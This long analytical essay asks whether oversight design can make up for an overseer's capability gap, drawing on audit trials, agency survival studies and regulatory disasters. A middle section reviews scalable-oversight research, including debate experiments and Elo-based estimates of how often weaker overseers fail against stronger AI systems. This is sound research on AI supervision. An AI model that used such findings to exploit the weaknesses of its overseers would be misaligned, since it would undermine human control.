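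The researchers built a mathematical model to separate the effect of the number of inspections from the effect of how the board allocated them. In the model, a regulator sees an imperfect signal of each plant's pollution and sends inspectors where they will reduce it most. The researchers used the experiment to estimate the model's main quantities. In their simulations, the board's targeted inspections reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. That ratio depends on the assumption that the board was really trying to reduce pollution. Taking discretion away from a board that chose its targets for worse reasons would do less harm.

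The inspectors knew enough to do much better than chance, but the board's information about pollution was still poor, and the researchers concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions. This is evidence that the capability gap matters as well.

Both experiments used random assignment. Assigning auditors at random helped because plants wanted lenient ones, but choosing inspection targets at random did harm because inspectors had some idea where the worst pollution was. Anyone writing a rule that removes discretion therefore has to consider who holds it and what they know. A law requiring an AI testing institute to examine models on a fixed rota might protect it from accusations of favouritism, but would also stop it from concentrating on the model that worried its staff.

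### Why the two trials do not settle the question

The two experiments differ in too many ways to show that design matters more than the inspector's strength, even though changing the auditors' incentives cut false reports by 80% and doubling inspections achieved little.

| | Audit trial | Inspection trial |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the checking | Private audit firms | The board's own inspectors |
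| What changed in the rules | Random assignment of auditors, central pay, re-checks, a bonus for accuracy | Random choice of plants for the extra inspections |
| What changed in resources | A fee of 45,000 rupees instead of about 24,000, plus the colleges' staff time | More than twice as many inspections |
| Effect on reports | About 80% less false reporting of compliance | Does not apply |
| Effect on plants | Average pollution down 0.21 standard deviations, no clear rise in compliance | A slight rise in compliance |

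Each experiment changed both design and resources. The audit reform changed the rules, but it also nearly doubled auditors' pay and brought in a second set of skilled people to check them. The inspection trial added capacity but also removed a feature of the board's design that had been working.

The trials also differ in the outcomes they measured. The 80% figure describes what auditors reported, and the inspection trial had no equivalent measure. Both trials did measure compliance with the legal limits, and neither reform improved it much. There is still stronger evidence that the audit reform changed what plants did, because average pollution fell in that trial, but the difference between the two reforms is smaller than the headline figures suggest.

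A cleaner experiment would have had four groups of plants: one with better incentives for inspectors, one with more inspections that the board could target as it liked, one with both and one with neither. Even this experiment would have compared design with only one part of the capability gap, resources. Neither trial changed how well the inspectors understood what they were inspecting.

### Who pays for a credit rating

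Gujarat's auditors were small firms in a market where everybody expected cheating. Credit rating agencies, which grade how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds, have far more of a reputation to lose. In July 1974 one of the largest, Standard & Poor's (S&P), switched from charging investors, who want to know if a bond is risky, to charging the companies that issue the bonds. Those companies want a high rating because it lets them borrow more cheaply. S&P's rival Moody's had made the same change four years earlier.

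This created a natural experiment, in which events outside researchers' control produce something like a treatment group and a control group. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. Once S&P also charged issuers, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A general improvement in the bond market would have lifted both agencies' ratings, so it cannot explain why S&P caught up.

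The increase in S&P's ratings was small, about a fifth of a rating category on average. It lowered the interest rate on a bond by roughly a tenth of a percentage point, which Jiang and colleagues estimate saved $51,000 a year in 1974 money. It occurred only where S&P had most to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as on bonds likely to bring in higher fees.

*The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) examined the same change and found that agencies paid by issuers became more accurate and timely predictors of default, relative to agencies paid by investors. On this reading, S&P's ratings rose because they had become more informative. The two findings can both be true, since if S&P had previously been too harsh on some companies, raising their ratings would please them and also make the ratings more accurate.

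Rating agencies paid by investors are not necessarily neutral, since an investor who already owns a bond has reasons to want a good rating for it. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which the client's investment position biased participants' ratings, but less so when the rated company had more sophisticated investors. The evidence is preliminary, but it suggests that skilled readers can partly offset a rater's bad incentives. If the same is true of AI auditors paid by developers, a badly designed arrangement would do less damage where outsiders understood the audit reports well enough to challenge them.

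### A weaker judge and a stronger debater

None of these studies varied how much more the overseen party understood than the overseer. Laboratory experiments with language models can, because a researcher can pair a weak judge with a strong model, then change either the procedure or the pair while holding the other fixed. This work is part of "scalable oversight," the search for ways to supervise systems more capable than their supervisors.

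The best-known procedure is debate. Two copies of a strong model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a weaker judge, human or machine, decides between them. The hope is that a lie is harder to defend than to expose, so a judge who could not find the truth alone can recognise it when each model points out the flaws in the other's case. The usual comparison is "consultancy", in which the judge hears from a single model that argues for the right answer half the time and the wrong answer otherwise. The judge is then in a similar position to an official who can consult only the company's own expert.

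*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) tested judges on questions about long stories. The debaters could read the story, but the judge could see only quotations from it. Without help, language-model judges chose the right one of two answers 48% of the time, no better than guessing, and human judges did so 60% of the time. After a debate, the figures rose to 76% and 88%, although the judges were no more able than before and still had not read the story.

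An earlier study with human debaters, *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* by Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), compared debate with consultancy. Judges were right 84% of the time after debates and 74% after consultancies. When the researchers compared these human experts with less skilled AI ones, they found evidence that greater skill made debate more accurate and consultancy less accurate.

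That result bears closely on whether design can compensate for a capability gap. A more skilled expert widens the gap between expert and judge. This hurts the judge in consultancy, because a better advocate for a wrong answer is more convincing, but it can help in debate, because the opponent is also better at exposing the error. The effect of the gap therefore depends on the procedure, and an overseer who cannot narrow the gap may still be able to benefit from it.

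Later results were less encouraging. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024) extended the tests to mathematics, coding, logic and questions about images. Debate beat consultancy on every task when the researchers assigned the consultant its answer at random. Debate also beat letting the judge answer alone when the debaters had read a text that the judge had not. When the judge and debaters had the same information and the debaters were only more capable, the results of that comparison were mixed. Stronger debaters still made judges more accurate, though by less than earlier studies had found.

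Debate therefore seems to help more when the judge lacks information than when the judge lacks ability. A judge who has not read a story can still understand a quotation from it, but one who cannot follow a proof may gain little from hearing two experts argue about it. Rost's distinction between opaque and incomprehensible reasoning predicts roughly this pattern, although the experiments used ordinary questions that people can answer and did not test reasoning that no human could follow.

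The debate experiments had to use questions with known answers, because researchers could not otherwise score the judge. They also guaranteed that one debater would argue for the truth. Outside the laboratory, two copies of a model might share the same mistaken belief or a reason to hide something, and then the judge would hear no useful objection. The experiments also put no outside pressure on the judge, such as a budget cut for an unwelcome verdict or a job offer for a welcome one. In Gujarat, where auditors already had the skill to find the truth, pressures of that kind were the main reason audits went wrong.

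### Putting numbers on the gap

*Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight* (2025), by Engels, Baek and colleagues, tries to measure how quickly oversight fails as the capability gap grows. It uses Elo scores, the chess rating system, in which a player 400 points behind should win about one game in eleven. The paper gives models a general Elo score for overall capability, then estimates how well models of different strengths perform as overseer or overseen in four games: debate; Mafia, a party game about finding hidden enemies; a search for a flaw planted in computer code; and a war game.

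They then calculated how often oversight would succeed against a system 400 points ahead, allowing for a chain in which each trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks the next. The success rates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the planted flaw and 9.4% for the war game. The rates fell further against stronger systems.

At the same capability gap, oversight was about five times as likely to succeed in one game as in another. Procedure alone does not explain this difference, because the games also set different tasks, and finding a hidden flaw in code may be harder than judging an argument. Even in the best case, oversight failed almost half the time, a rate few people would accept from a body guarding against a catastrophe.

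A simplified version of the framework shows how design and gap can trade off. Let g be the overseer's disadvantage in Elo points and h the head start that a good procedure gives it. The chance that oversight succeeds is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((g − h)/400))

With no head start and a gap of 400 points, P is 9%. A procedure that provides a 400-point head start raises P to 50%, the same as if there were no gap. In the full framework the gain can be smaller, because a model's score in a game can level off when the model is too weak to play properly or has nothing left to improve.

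The formula also shows when a chain of overseers is worth building. Suppose the procedure gives the overseer a head start of 400 points at every step. A single step across a gap of 400 then succeeds 50% of the time. Splitting the gap into two steps of 200 gives each a 76% chance of success, and both succeed 58% of the time. With four steps the figure drops to 52%, because each extra step is another chance to fail. If the procedure gives no head start, splitting the gap in two lowers the chance of success from 9% to 6%.

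## Statistical studies of which public bodies survive

Two years of data on Gujarat's factories are too little to tell whether a reformed arrangement would still work after two elections and a budget crisis. To study survival over longer periods, political scientists have collected the founding and closing dates of public bodies, sometimes over most of a century, and looked for features that the long-lived ones shared. They use these data to test whether insulation, such as a founding statute or a board, protects a body from closure. The data cover ordinary agencies, from housing lenders to railway pension boards, and include no AI bodies.

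### How survival analysis works

Comparing average lifespans is misleading when many of the bodies still exist. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, founded in 1934, was still operating in 2007. Leaving it out of the average, or counting 2007 as the year it closed, would make public bodies look shorter-lived than they are. Survival analysis treats it as a censored case, meaning that it is known to have lasted at least 73 years but its full lifespan is unknown.

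The method calculates a hazard for each year, which is the chance that a body closes in that year if it has lasted until then. Suppose 100 bodies start together, 10 close in the first year, and 18 of the remaining 90 close in the second. The hazard is 10% and then 20%, and the share that survives both years is 0.9 × 0.8, or 72%. A survival curve plots that share against age. The calculation includes a body that still exists when the records end, but only up to the age it had reached by then.

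To compare designs, most researchers use the Cox model:

hazard at age t = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the hazard for a body with none of the features under study. Each x is a feature, such as 1 if the body has a board and 0 if not, and each b measures how much that feature raises or lowers the hazard. The hazard ratio is exp(b). If it is 2, a body with the feature is twice as likely to close in any given year as a similar body without it.

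### Kaufman's question and Lewis's answer

Scholars of government long believed that agencies rarely disappear. *The Life and Death of Public Organizations* (Boin, Kuipers and Steenbergen, 2010) traces the statistical debate to Herbert Kaufman, who reported in 1976 that only 15% of the US federal agencies that existed in 1923 had disappeared by 1973. Kaufman admitted that his selection favoured continuity. Many of the agencies he studied carried out core functions of the state, and he missed any agency that was both created and closed between the two dates.

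David Lewis later followed a larger group, 426 federal bodies that existed in 1946, and found that fewer than 40% were left in 1997. His result differs greatly from Kaufman's, partly because they defined an organisation's death differently. Kaufman counted a death only when the boundary around the organisation's group of people disappeared, whereas Lewis also counted a change of both name and function.

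Lewis found that public bodies were less likely to be closed if they stood outside existing departments, had heads with fixed terms, and limited how many appointees could come from one party. Bodies created by executive order were more likely to be closed. The reasoning is that politicians who create an agency know their opponents will win an election one day, so they build in safeguards while they can. If this is right, a legislature could protect an AI oversight body by including such safeguards when creating it.

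### Sixty-three bodies from the New Deal

Boin and colleagues tested Lewis's explanation on the 63 federal bodies that Franklin Roosevelt's administration set up in his first term. All of them began during the Depression, under the same president and with the same party controlling Congress, so the political conditions when they were created differed much less than in Lewis's data.

Sixteen of the 63 still existed at the end of 2007. More than half lasted 12 years or less, but bodies that survived their first two decades tended to last a long time. Of the closures, 83% happened while Roosevelt's own party, the Democrats, held both the presidency and Congress. Ronald Reagan, who had promised to cut back the bureaucracy, abolished none. Insulating a body against a hostile successor is of little use if its own side closes it.

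Average lifespans seem to support Lewis strongly:

| Feature | Bodies with it | Average lifespan with it (years) | Average lifespan without it (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creation by law | 25 | 36.9 | 22.8 |
| Creation by executive or departmental order | 8 | 8.5 | 31.3 |
| No other agency above it | 27 | 35.9 | 22.8 |
| Board or commission at its head | 30 | 33.7 | 23.6 |
| Place inside a cabinet department | 21 | 20.6 | 32.3 |
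| Sunset clause (a planned end) | 11 | 21.6 | 29.8 |
| Relief of poverty and unemployment as its task | 8 | 8.1 | 31.3 |

These averages include the 16 survivors at their ages in 2007, and those 16 account for nearly two-thirds of all the years in the data. A gap between two averages therefore mostly reflects how many of the 16 are in each group. None of the eight bodies that began with an order can be a survivor, because their lifespans total only 68 years.

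Boin and colleagues put the features into a Cox model together, along with wars, unemployment and party control, and found no statistically significant effect of creation by law or by order. This is weaker evidence against Lewis than it seems, because only eight of the bodies were created by order. Their estimated hazard was about twice that of bodies whose legal origin fell between the two, but the data are consistent with anything from a slightly lower hazard to one nearly five times as high.

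Boards and independence did have significant effects, but these reversed with age. For a board, the estimated hazard ratio at age t is

exp(3.447 − 1.851 × ln t)

which falls below 1 at about six and a half years. For independence, meaning that no other agency stands above the body, the change comes at about five and a half. Putting different ages into the two formulas gives:

| Age of the body | Hazard ratio for having a board | Hazard ratio for independence |
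|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 8.7 | 3.2 |
| 5 years | 1.6 | 1.1 |
| 10 years | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| 20 years | 0.12 | 0.22 |

Young bodies with a board were much more likely to close than young bodies with a single head, while older bodies with a board were much less likely to close than their single-headed counterparts. On these figures, if a legislature gave a new AI agency a board and independent status, neither feature would help it survive until it was about six years old.

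The exact ratios are not very reliable. Boin and colleagues point out that following 63 bodies year by year produces 1,854 observations, but only 47 are closures, and the model estimates 20 coefficients from them. The results for distance from the president are even less reliable. When the researchers measured distance on a five-point scale, it raised the hazard of closure at first and lowered it after about 4.4 years. When they instead grouped bodies into categories inside and outside the president's direct reach, being outside lowered the hazard at first and raised it after about 14 years. They prefer the simpler coding, but because the result reverses with the coding, it is a poor guide to drafting a statute.

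In the model, the hazard was about nine times as high when Republicans controlled the House of Representatives, though this estimate is also very imprecise. Boin and colleagues conclude that no combination of features guarantees survival, and that designers should aim for bodies that can adapt.

### Staff and flexibility in international organisations

If public bodies survive by adapting, written rules that make change easier should help them last. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, tested this on 150 international organisations that existed between 1815 and 2014. They recorded whether each founding treaty let members withdraw, provided for amendments or an end date, left the mandate loosely worded, and allowed decisions by majority vote. By 2014, 36 of the organisations had died, 16 had been replaced by a successor, 9 had merged into another organisation,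 and 89 still existed.

None of the treaty clauses had a detectable effect on survival, but majority voting did. As with the New Deal boards, organisations that used it had a higher risk of death in roughly the first decade and a lower risk afterwards. Debre and Dijkstra acknowledge that the treaties varied little, which weakens the finding on clauses. Most follow the same template, and only about a quarter lack a procedure for amendment or withdrawal. The study also measured whether an organisation survived, not whether it kept its methods up to date. An AI law that requires a yearly review of testing methods might greatly improve the tests without helping the institute survive.

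Staff size was the strongest predictor of survival. In the model for the years since 1945, an organisation with more than 50 permanent staff had a hazard of death about 89% lower than one with a smaller staff. War between members, falling national incomes and the spread of democracy among members had no clear effect.

Debre and Dijkstra suggest that a large staff could help an organisation survive by brokering compromises between governments, finding new work when the old work runs out, and recruiting allies. When the United States stopped funding the UN agency for Palestinian refugees in 2018, the agency campaigned for other governments to pay more and kept operating. Staff also have jobs and pensions to defend, which gives them a reason to keep an organisation open whether or not it does any good.

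The researchers' measure of staff size could exaggerate its effect on survival. They used the figure for the last year each organisation appears in the data, and an organisation about to close may already have shrunk. Exact numbers existed for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of those without them had failed. Where historical sources gave no sign of a sizeable staff, the researchers classed the organisation as small. However, they checked older yearbooks and found that very few organisations had moved between the two size classes.

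Money and staff are part of the capability gap as well as a body's means of defending itself, but this result does not show that the gap matters more than design. The data record only how many people an organisation employed, so an AI institute with 200 staff would count as large even if it faced companies with thousands. Neither this study nor the New Deal one recorded how well a body understood its subject.

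Only four of the large organisations closed. Three of them, including the League of Nations, did so after upheavals on the scale of the Second World War or the end of the Cold War. The fourth, the Intergovernmental Bureau for Informatics, dealt with computing, and its position was closer to that of an AI oversight body, though it is only a single case. It had plenty of staff but closed because its field was changing rapidly and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, was competing with it.

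### Changing the mission before or after Congress acts

In *Does organizational adaptation really matter?*, Boin, Kofman and colleagues (2016) studied the changes agencies actually made, rather than whether their rules permitted change. They followed 142 independent US federal agencies from 1933 to 2011, of which 74 closed, and used each year's entry in the official government directory to identify which purposes an agency had added to its mission or dropped. Forty-two agencies never changed their mission, while 13 changed it at least 20 times.

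Many scholars of public administration hold that an agency must keep adapting to keep its supporters. Organisational ecologists, who study organisations much as biologists study species, reply that change takes a lot of resources, usually comes too late, and damages a reputation for reliability. The results supported neither view, as changing an agency's mission made no clear difference to its survival overall.

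The effect of a mission change depended heavily on its timing. An agency that changed its mission two years before Congress passed a law affecting it had about four times the hazard of closure, while one that did so two years after such a law had about an eighth of the usual hazard. The researchers conclude that agencies do best to wait for a clear instruction from legislators. They suggest that unprompted change attracts political attention and makes people suspect something is wrong.

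An agency may rewrite its mission, or Congress may legislate, because the agency is already in trouble. The early change would then be a symptom of the danger instead of its cause. Such changes were also rare, occurring in about one in a hundred of the 4,885 agency-years in the data, so a handful of closures could have produced the result.

Even if the advice were sound, it would be awkward for an AI body to follow, because models change faster than legislatures act. An institute that waited for instructions might survive with an obsolete mandate. But an institute can change its methods without changing its purpose, as Britain's AISI did when it tightened its cyber tests in August 2026. The American researchers did not measure such changes in working practice.

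The same study gives better evidence on legal origin than the New Deal data. It ranks agencies on a four-level scale, from an act of Congress through a reorganisation plan and an executive order to a departmental order. Each step down multiplied the hazard by about 1.56, so an agency created by executive order would have roughly 2.4 times the hazard of one created by an act of Congress. A sunset clause raised the hazard by a factor of about 2.5 to 2.8, and a budget in the lowest quarter more than tripled it. Agencies with a board had a lower hazard, but the difference could be due to chance.

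This supports writing an AI institute's role into law and funding it properly. But the figures may not apply to existing institutes. Boin and colleagues left out units inside cabinet departments, partly because those units' dependence on the executive might itself explain how long they lasted. The British and American AI institutes are both such units.

### Strong from birth, or favoured from birth

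Agencies with a statute might survive longer than those without one even if the statute does nothing to protect them. In a hypothetical group of 200 new agencies, half are popular with the politicians in power. Legislators give a statute to 80 of the popular agencies and 20 of the unpopular ones. Over the next 20 years, 80% of the popular agencies and 30% of the unpopular ones survive, whether or not they have a statute. As a result, 70 of the 100 agencies with a statute survive, compared with 40 of the 100 without one.

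| | Number | Survivors from the popular group | Survivors from the unpopular group | Share surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agencies with a statute | 100 | 64 | 6 | 70% |
| Agencies without one | 100 | 16 | 24 | 40% |

Survival data cannot easily rule out that politics decides both an agency's design and whether it survives. Suppose popular agencies are more likely both to be given statutes and to survive. A researcher who did not know which agencies were popular would find that those with statutes were far more likely to survive, even if the statutes did nothing. Debre and Dijkstra accept that international organisations may be strong because powerful states invested in them, and they claim only to have found an association. Boin and colleagues say they did not measure political support in their mission study.

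The New Deal data only partly solve the problem. A single administration created every body in the sample, but it cared more about some of the 63 than others and meant some to be temporary. Relief agencies lasted 8.1 years on average because the emergency ended. A government in a hurry may well set up a temporary agency by order, and the agency's short life and weak legal basis would then both result from the kind of job it was given.

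Even a perfect estimate of survival would not show whether the surviving bodies were doing their work. *Coming to Terms with Termination of Public Organizations* (Kuipers, Yesilkagit and Carroll, 2017) describes the history of the Australian Wheat Board, which began as an institution rooted in farmers' shared values. It survived by becoming a grain trader willing to sell wheat by any means necessary, until a scandal over sales to Iraq ended it. A survival analysis would count the years in which the Board drifted from its original values as a success.

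Results also depend on what each researcher counts as a death. Kuipers and colleagues compared 12 studies of public bodies and found that some treated any renaming as the end of an organisation, while others counted only its disappearance. Where they could calculate a rate, between 0.4% and 3.1% of bodies ended each year. The New Deal study counts mergers and splits as deaths, but not changes to a body's name and some of its functions, so the renamed American and British AI institutes would count as survivors, though under Lewis's rule they might not.

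The review also found mixed evidence on design. Of the six studies that tested whether a basis in law helps a body survive, three found that it did and three found no effect. Results also conflict on whether being at arm's length from government helps. The findings are more consistent on political turnover, which shortened bodies' lives in six of the eight studies that tested it, and on function. Regulators outlasted other bodies in four studies out of five, while advisory bodies died sooner in two out of three. An AI institute that can test and report but cannot order anything seems closer to an advisory body than to a regulator. However, none of these studies can show whether regulators survive because of their powers or because governments find them harder to do without.

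### Independence on paper and in practice

Survival studies measure a body's formal independence, as recorded in law or an official directory. Its actual independence shows in such things as whether it publishes findings that embarrass the government and whether its leaders keep their jobs afterwards. The two can diverge suddenly, as they did at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law.

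Congress designed the FTC in 1914 with most of the insulation that Lewis describes. It has five commissioners with seven-year terms, and the law let a president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the two Democratic commissioners, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He cited none of those grounds and told them their continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and Slaughter sued over her dismissal.

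On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled six to three against Slaughter in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026). Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the Constitution gives executive power to the President alone, who can answer to voters for how officials use it only if he can remove them. The Court overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision that had upheld FTC commissioners' protection from removal without cause. The Congressional Research Service notes in *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) that courts had at first applied that precedent broadly to other multi-member agencies.

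The FTC still exists, so every survival study would count it as surviving throughout. A researcher coding its statute would also have rated it as well insulated until June 2026, fifteen months after its members' protection from dismissal had failed in practice. The American evidence that boards help older agencies comes almost entirely from the decades in which *Humphrey's Executor* was law. A board still has several members rather than a single head, but a president who can dismiss any of them can decide who stays, and nobody yet knows how much of the benefit remains.

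Roberts's argument is a serious objection to insulation as well as a legal obstacle. He held that freeing officials from the president often just makes them more subservient to Congress. The New Deal researchers raise a related worry that an agency loses a reason to perform well if nobody can threaten to close it. In an AI body, however, officials without protection risk more by reporting bad news.

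In this ruling, the Court did not define the limits of executive power, and it left open whether Congress can protect officials from dismissal if their bodies exercise no such power. It also set aside the question of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) reports a separate decision the same day, in which the Court found that the administration had not given a Federal Reserve official a chance to argue her case when Trump tried to dismiss her.

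Congress may therefore have to choose between giving an AI oversight body enforcement powers and protecting its leaders from dismissal. An agency that could fine a developer or block a release would be exercising executive power, and the president could dismiss its leaders at will. Congress might be able to protect the leaders of an institute that only tested models and published the results, though no court has decided this, and companies could ignore its findings. Protection from dismissal would not secure the institute's budget. In 1995 a new Republican majority in Congress refused to fund the US Bureau of Mines, which dated from the early twentieth century, and the bureau closed within three months, with the loss of more than 1,200 jobs.

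The decision could eventually help researchers separate the effects of an agency's design from those of political favour, because it removed the same protection from many agencies at once, for reasons unrelated to any one agency's popularity. If this protection helps agencies, those that lost it should now fare worse than similar agencies that never had it. The comparison will take years, and researchers will have to allow for the fact that the president who won the case also decides whom to dismiss.

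## Inquiries into earlier failures of technical regulators

Inquiries after disasters can show whether a regulator was doing its job, which survival data cannot, because investigators can read the agency's files and question its staff. Inquiries into a nuclear accident, an oil spill and two air crashes have described what the regulators did not know beforehand and which of their own arrangements failed.

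### Promoter and inspector under one roof

On 11 March 2011 a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan, knocked out its power and led to meltdowns in three reactors. Its defences were designed for a wave of about six metres. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company, had calculated in 2008 that a wave of more than 15 metres was possible, but gave the regulator that figure only four days before the disaster.

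Japan's nuclear regulator, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency, was part of the ministry that promoted nuclear power, and officials moved between regulation and promotion. In 2012 a commission set up by the Japanese parliament concluded that the Fukushima accident was man-made and that the power companies had captured their regulators. This looks like a failure of design, since an official who found a danger that was expensive to fix would have made trouble for his own ministry.

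But Japan had a second safety body, the Nuclear Safety Commission, which sat outside that ministry. According to the parliamentary inquiry, it told the power companies they did not need to plan for a long loss of power, then asked them to write the justification. The commission was independent of the ministry but still depended on the companies' knowledge. Having two safety bodies added little redundancy because both relied on the same companies.

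A later think-tank inquiry, Asia Pacific Initiative's *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2022), contrasts two styles of regulation. In the "homework" style, the regulator gives the operator a list of tasks, and the plant counts as safe once the operator completes them. In the objective-driven style, which the inquiry associates with the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the regulator sets a goal, such as protecting residents in an accident, and the operator decides how to meet it.

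A list of specific requirements protects people only from dangers that the regulator thought of. An objective also covers the dangers it missed, but judging whether an operator's plan meets an objective takes more expertise than checking it against a list. A weak regulator that switched to objectives might accept whatever the operator proposed.

In 2012 Japan replaced both bodies with a Nuclear Regulation Authority, whose five commissioners need parliament's approval, and limited its staff's return to ministries that promote nuclear power. In 2014 the authority absorbed a technical agency with several hundred specialists. In 2024 it refused to let a reactor at Tsuruga restart because of a possible active fault beneath it, its first such refusal. The new authority seems stricter, but Japan improved its regulator's independence and expertise within two years of each other, so it is hard to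 tell how much each contributed.

The United States had a similar arrangement for offshore oil. The Minerals Management Service (MMS), created in 1982, leased the seabed to oil companies, collected the revenue and inspected the rigs. By 2010 it collected $13 billion a year, 95% of the revenue of its parent, the Interior Department, according to a case study by the Institute for Environmental Diplomacy & Security (2021). A single programme with about 900 staff handled leasing, permits and enforcement.

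On 20 April 2010 an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig in the Gulf of Mexico killed 11 workers, and more than four million barrels of oil escaped. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling, appointed by President Obama, traced the blowout to mistakes by BP, Halliburton and Transocean, but also called for a regulator with more political autonomy and technical expertise. It found that the existing regulator, the Minerals Management Service, had a built-in incentive to promote drilling "from birth", as Safety+Health's *Blame to go around* reported. Bob Graham, the commission's co-chairman, said that revenue had consistently come before safety, according to ENR's *Oil-Spill Panel Seeks Industry, Federal Actions*.

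Graham also said the regulators were "consistently outmatched", and plenty of evidence supports this. The rig was drilling through 5,000 feet of water and 13,000 feet of seabed. The agency's funding had stayed flat through two decades of rapid growth in deepwater drilling, according to a summary of the commission's findings by ARCUS, a consortium of Arctic researchers. A speaker at a 2010 U.S. House hearing complained that MMS had trouble recruiting engineers and left oil companies "on the honor system", free to decide how to comply with a safety rule.

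The Interior Department's inspector general found that inspectors were overworked and undertrained, and had no official procedures for some of their most important decisions. Supervisors did not always support inspectors who resisted industry influence, according to SEJ's *Report Finds Oil-Drilling Inspectors in Disarray*. Poor training is part of the capability gap, and unsupportive supervisors are closer to a design fault, but a tight budget or a department that wanted revenue could have caused both problems.

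The reforms that followed give some idea of what separating the functions could achieve. The Interior Secretary abolished MMS on 18 June 2010, less than two months after the explosion, and moved its work to a new bureau, according to the Department of the Interior's *OCS Safety Oversight Board Report*. The commission's co-chairmen objected that all the bureau's divisions still reported to the same official. The department later created separate bureaus for leasing and safety.

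Even then, *Oil and Gas Management*, a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that key challenges remained. A GAO official later described a "perpetual churn of restructuring" at the safety bureau. GAO also reported that the bureau had not filled the extra environmental oversight posts Congress had funded, and that its managers could not explain why. Creating a separate bureau for safety removed a conflict of interest but did not supply the missing expertise.

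In *Reform in Real Time*, the political scientist Christopher Carrigan finds that politicians and the public had long been shifting towards favouring production over safety before the Deepwater Horizon spill. In 2001, for example, President Bush's administration recommended incentives for offshore drilling, and he ordered agencies to speed up energy projects. The spill interrupted this trend only briefly, and attention had returned to encouraging exploration before engineers capped the well. If Carrigan is right, a separate safety agency would have faced much the same pressure as the Minerals Management Service did.

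### Judging engineers instead of aircraft

The sociologist John Downer studied how the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) oversees aircraft it does not fully understand. In *Trust and Technology* (2010), he argues that hiring more engineers would not solve the problem, because much of the relevant knowledge is tacit. People who have spent years designing a particular engine know which tests resemble real flight and which results look wrong, and they cannot write all of this down. The FAA therefore lets some of the manufacturer's engineers check designs on its behalf and concentrates on deciding whom to trust.

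An official can learn whether an engineer is careful, frank and willing to annoy a manager without knowing as much about engines as the engineer does. This is one of the best arguments that design can make up for a capability gap. Air travel also became extremely safe under a system that relied on such judgments, but in *Rational Accidents*, Downer attributes much of that record to manufacturers changing their designs slowly and learning from accidents over many millions of flights.

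The method failed with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA certified in March 2017. A Lion Air flight crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed the following March, killing 157 (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020). In both crashes, a faulty reading from a single sensor caused software called MCAS to push the aircraft's nose down repeatedly. Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development, but some FAA officials who needed to know about the change were unaware of it.

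The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) lists production pressure, a culture of concealment and "conflicted representation" among the causes of the 737 MAX accidents. "Conflicted representation" refers to Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA while working for a company in a hurry to sell the aircraft. The committee's investigators also found that Boeing had withheld crucial information from the FAA in several instances, according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*.

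The committee's Democratic majority staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it partisan. But an international panel of aviation regulators had already found in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

The FAA had also changed how it selected the people it trusted at the manufacturer. It used to appoint individual engineers there, who dealt with it directly. From 2009, Boeing picked its own representatives, who reported to Boeing managers. The FAA still trusted these representatives but had lost much of its contact with them.

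An FAA engineer who had seen the final version of MCAS could have understood it, because the danger of relying on one sensor isn't hard to grasp. In Rost's terms, the software was opaque to the FAA but not incomprehensible, which suggests that oversight failed because of its design. Yet the FAA delegated so much work partly because it lacked the staff and specialised knowledge to do it all, so the capability gap had helped shape that design.

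In December 2020 Congress kept delegation but tightened its rules. It required the FAA to approve each of the manufacturer's representatives individually, set penalties for managers who interfere with their work, and made manufacturers tell the FAA more about systems critical to safety. Similarly, in 2019 the FAA stopped letting Boeing issue the final safety certificate for each new 737 MAX, but in September 2025 it let the company resume issuing some of them.

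An AI oversight body could also judge developers by their staff and track record. But a track record is most useful when the next product resembles the last. Boeing was still modifying the 737 half a century after its first flight in 1967, whereas AI companies replace their leading models within months.

### Inspectors who could visit only declared sites

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries do not divert nuclear material into weapons. Before 1991 its inspectors mostly examined material and buildings that governments had declared. They regularly visited Iraq's declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, while Iraq ran a secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in other buildings at the same complex. The inspectors would have recognised enrichment equipment if they had seen it.

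After the Gulf War, the UN Security Council demanded that Iraq let inspectors go wherever they needed to. In June 1991 a team photographed lorries carrying enrichment equipment away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Inspectors uncovered much of the nuclear programme within months. The IAEA had not become much more expert in that time, so of these cases, this one most clearly supports the importance of design. The evidence is imperfect, though, because the inspectors also had help from intelligence agencies and were dealing with a defeated government.

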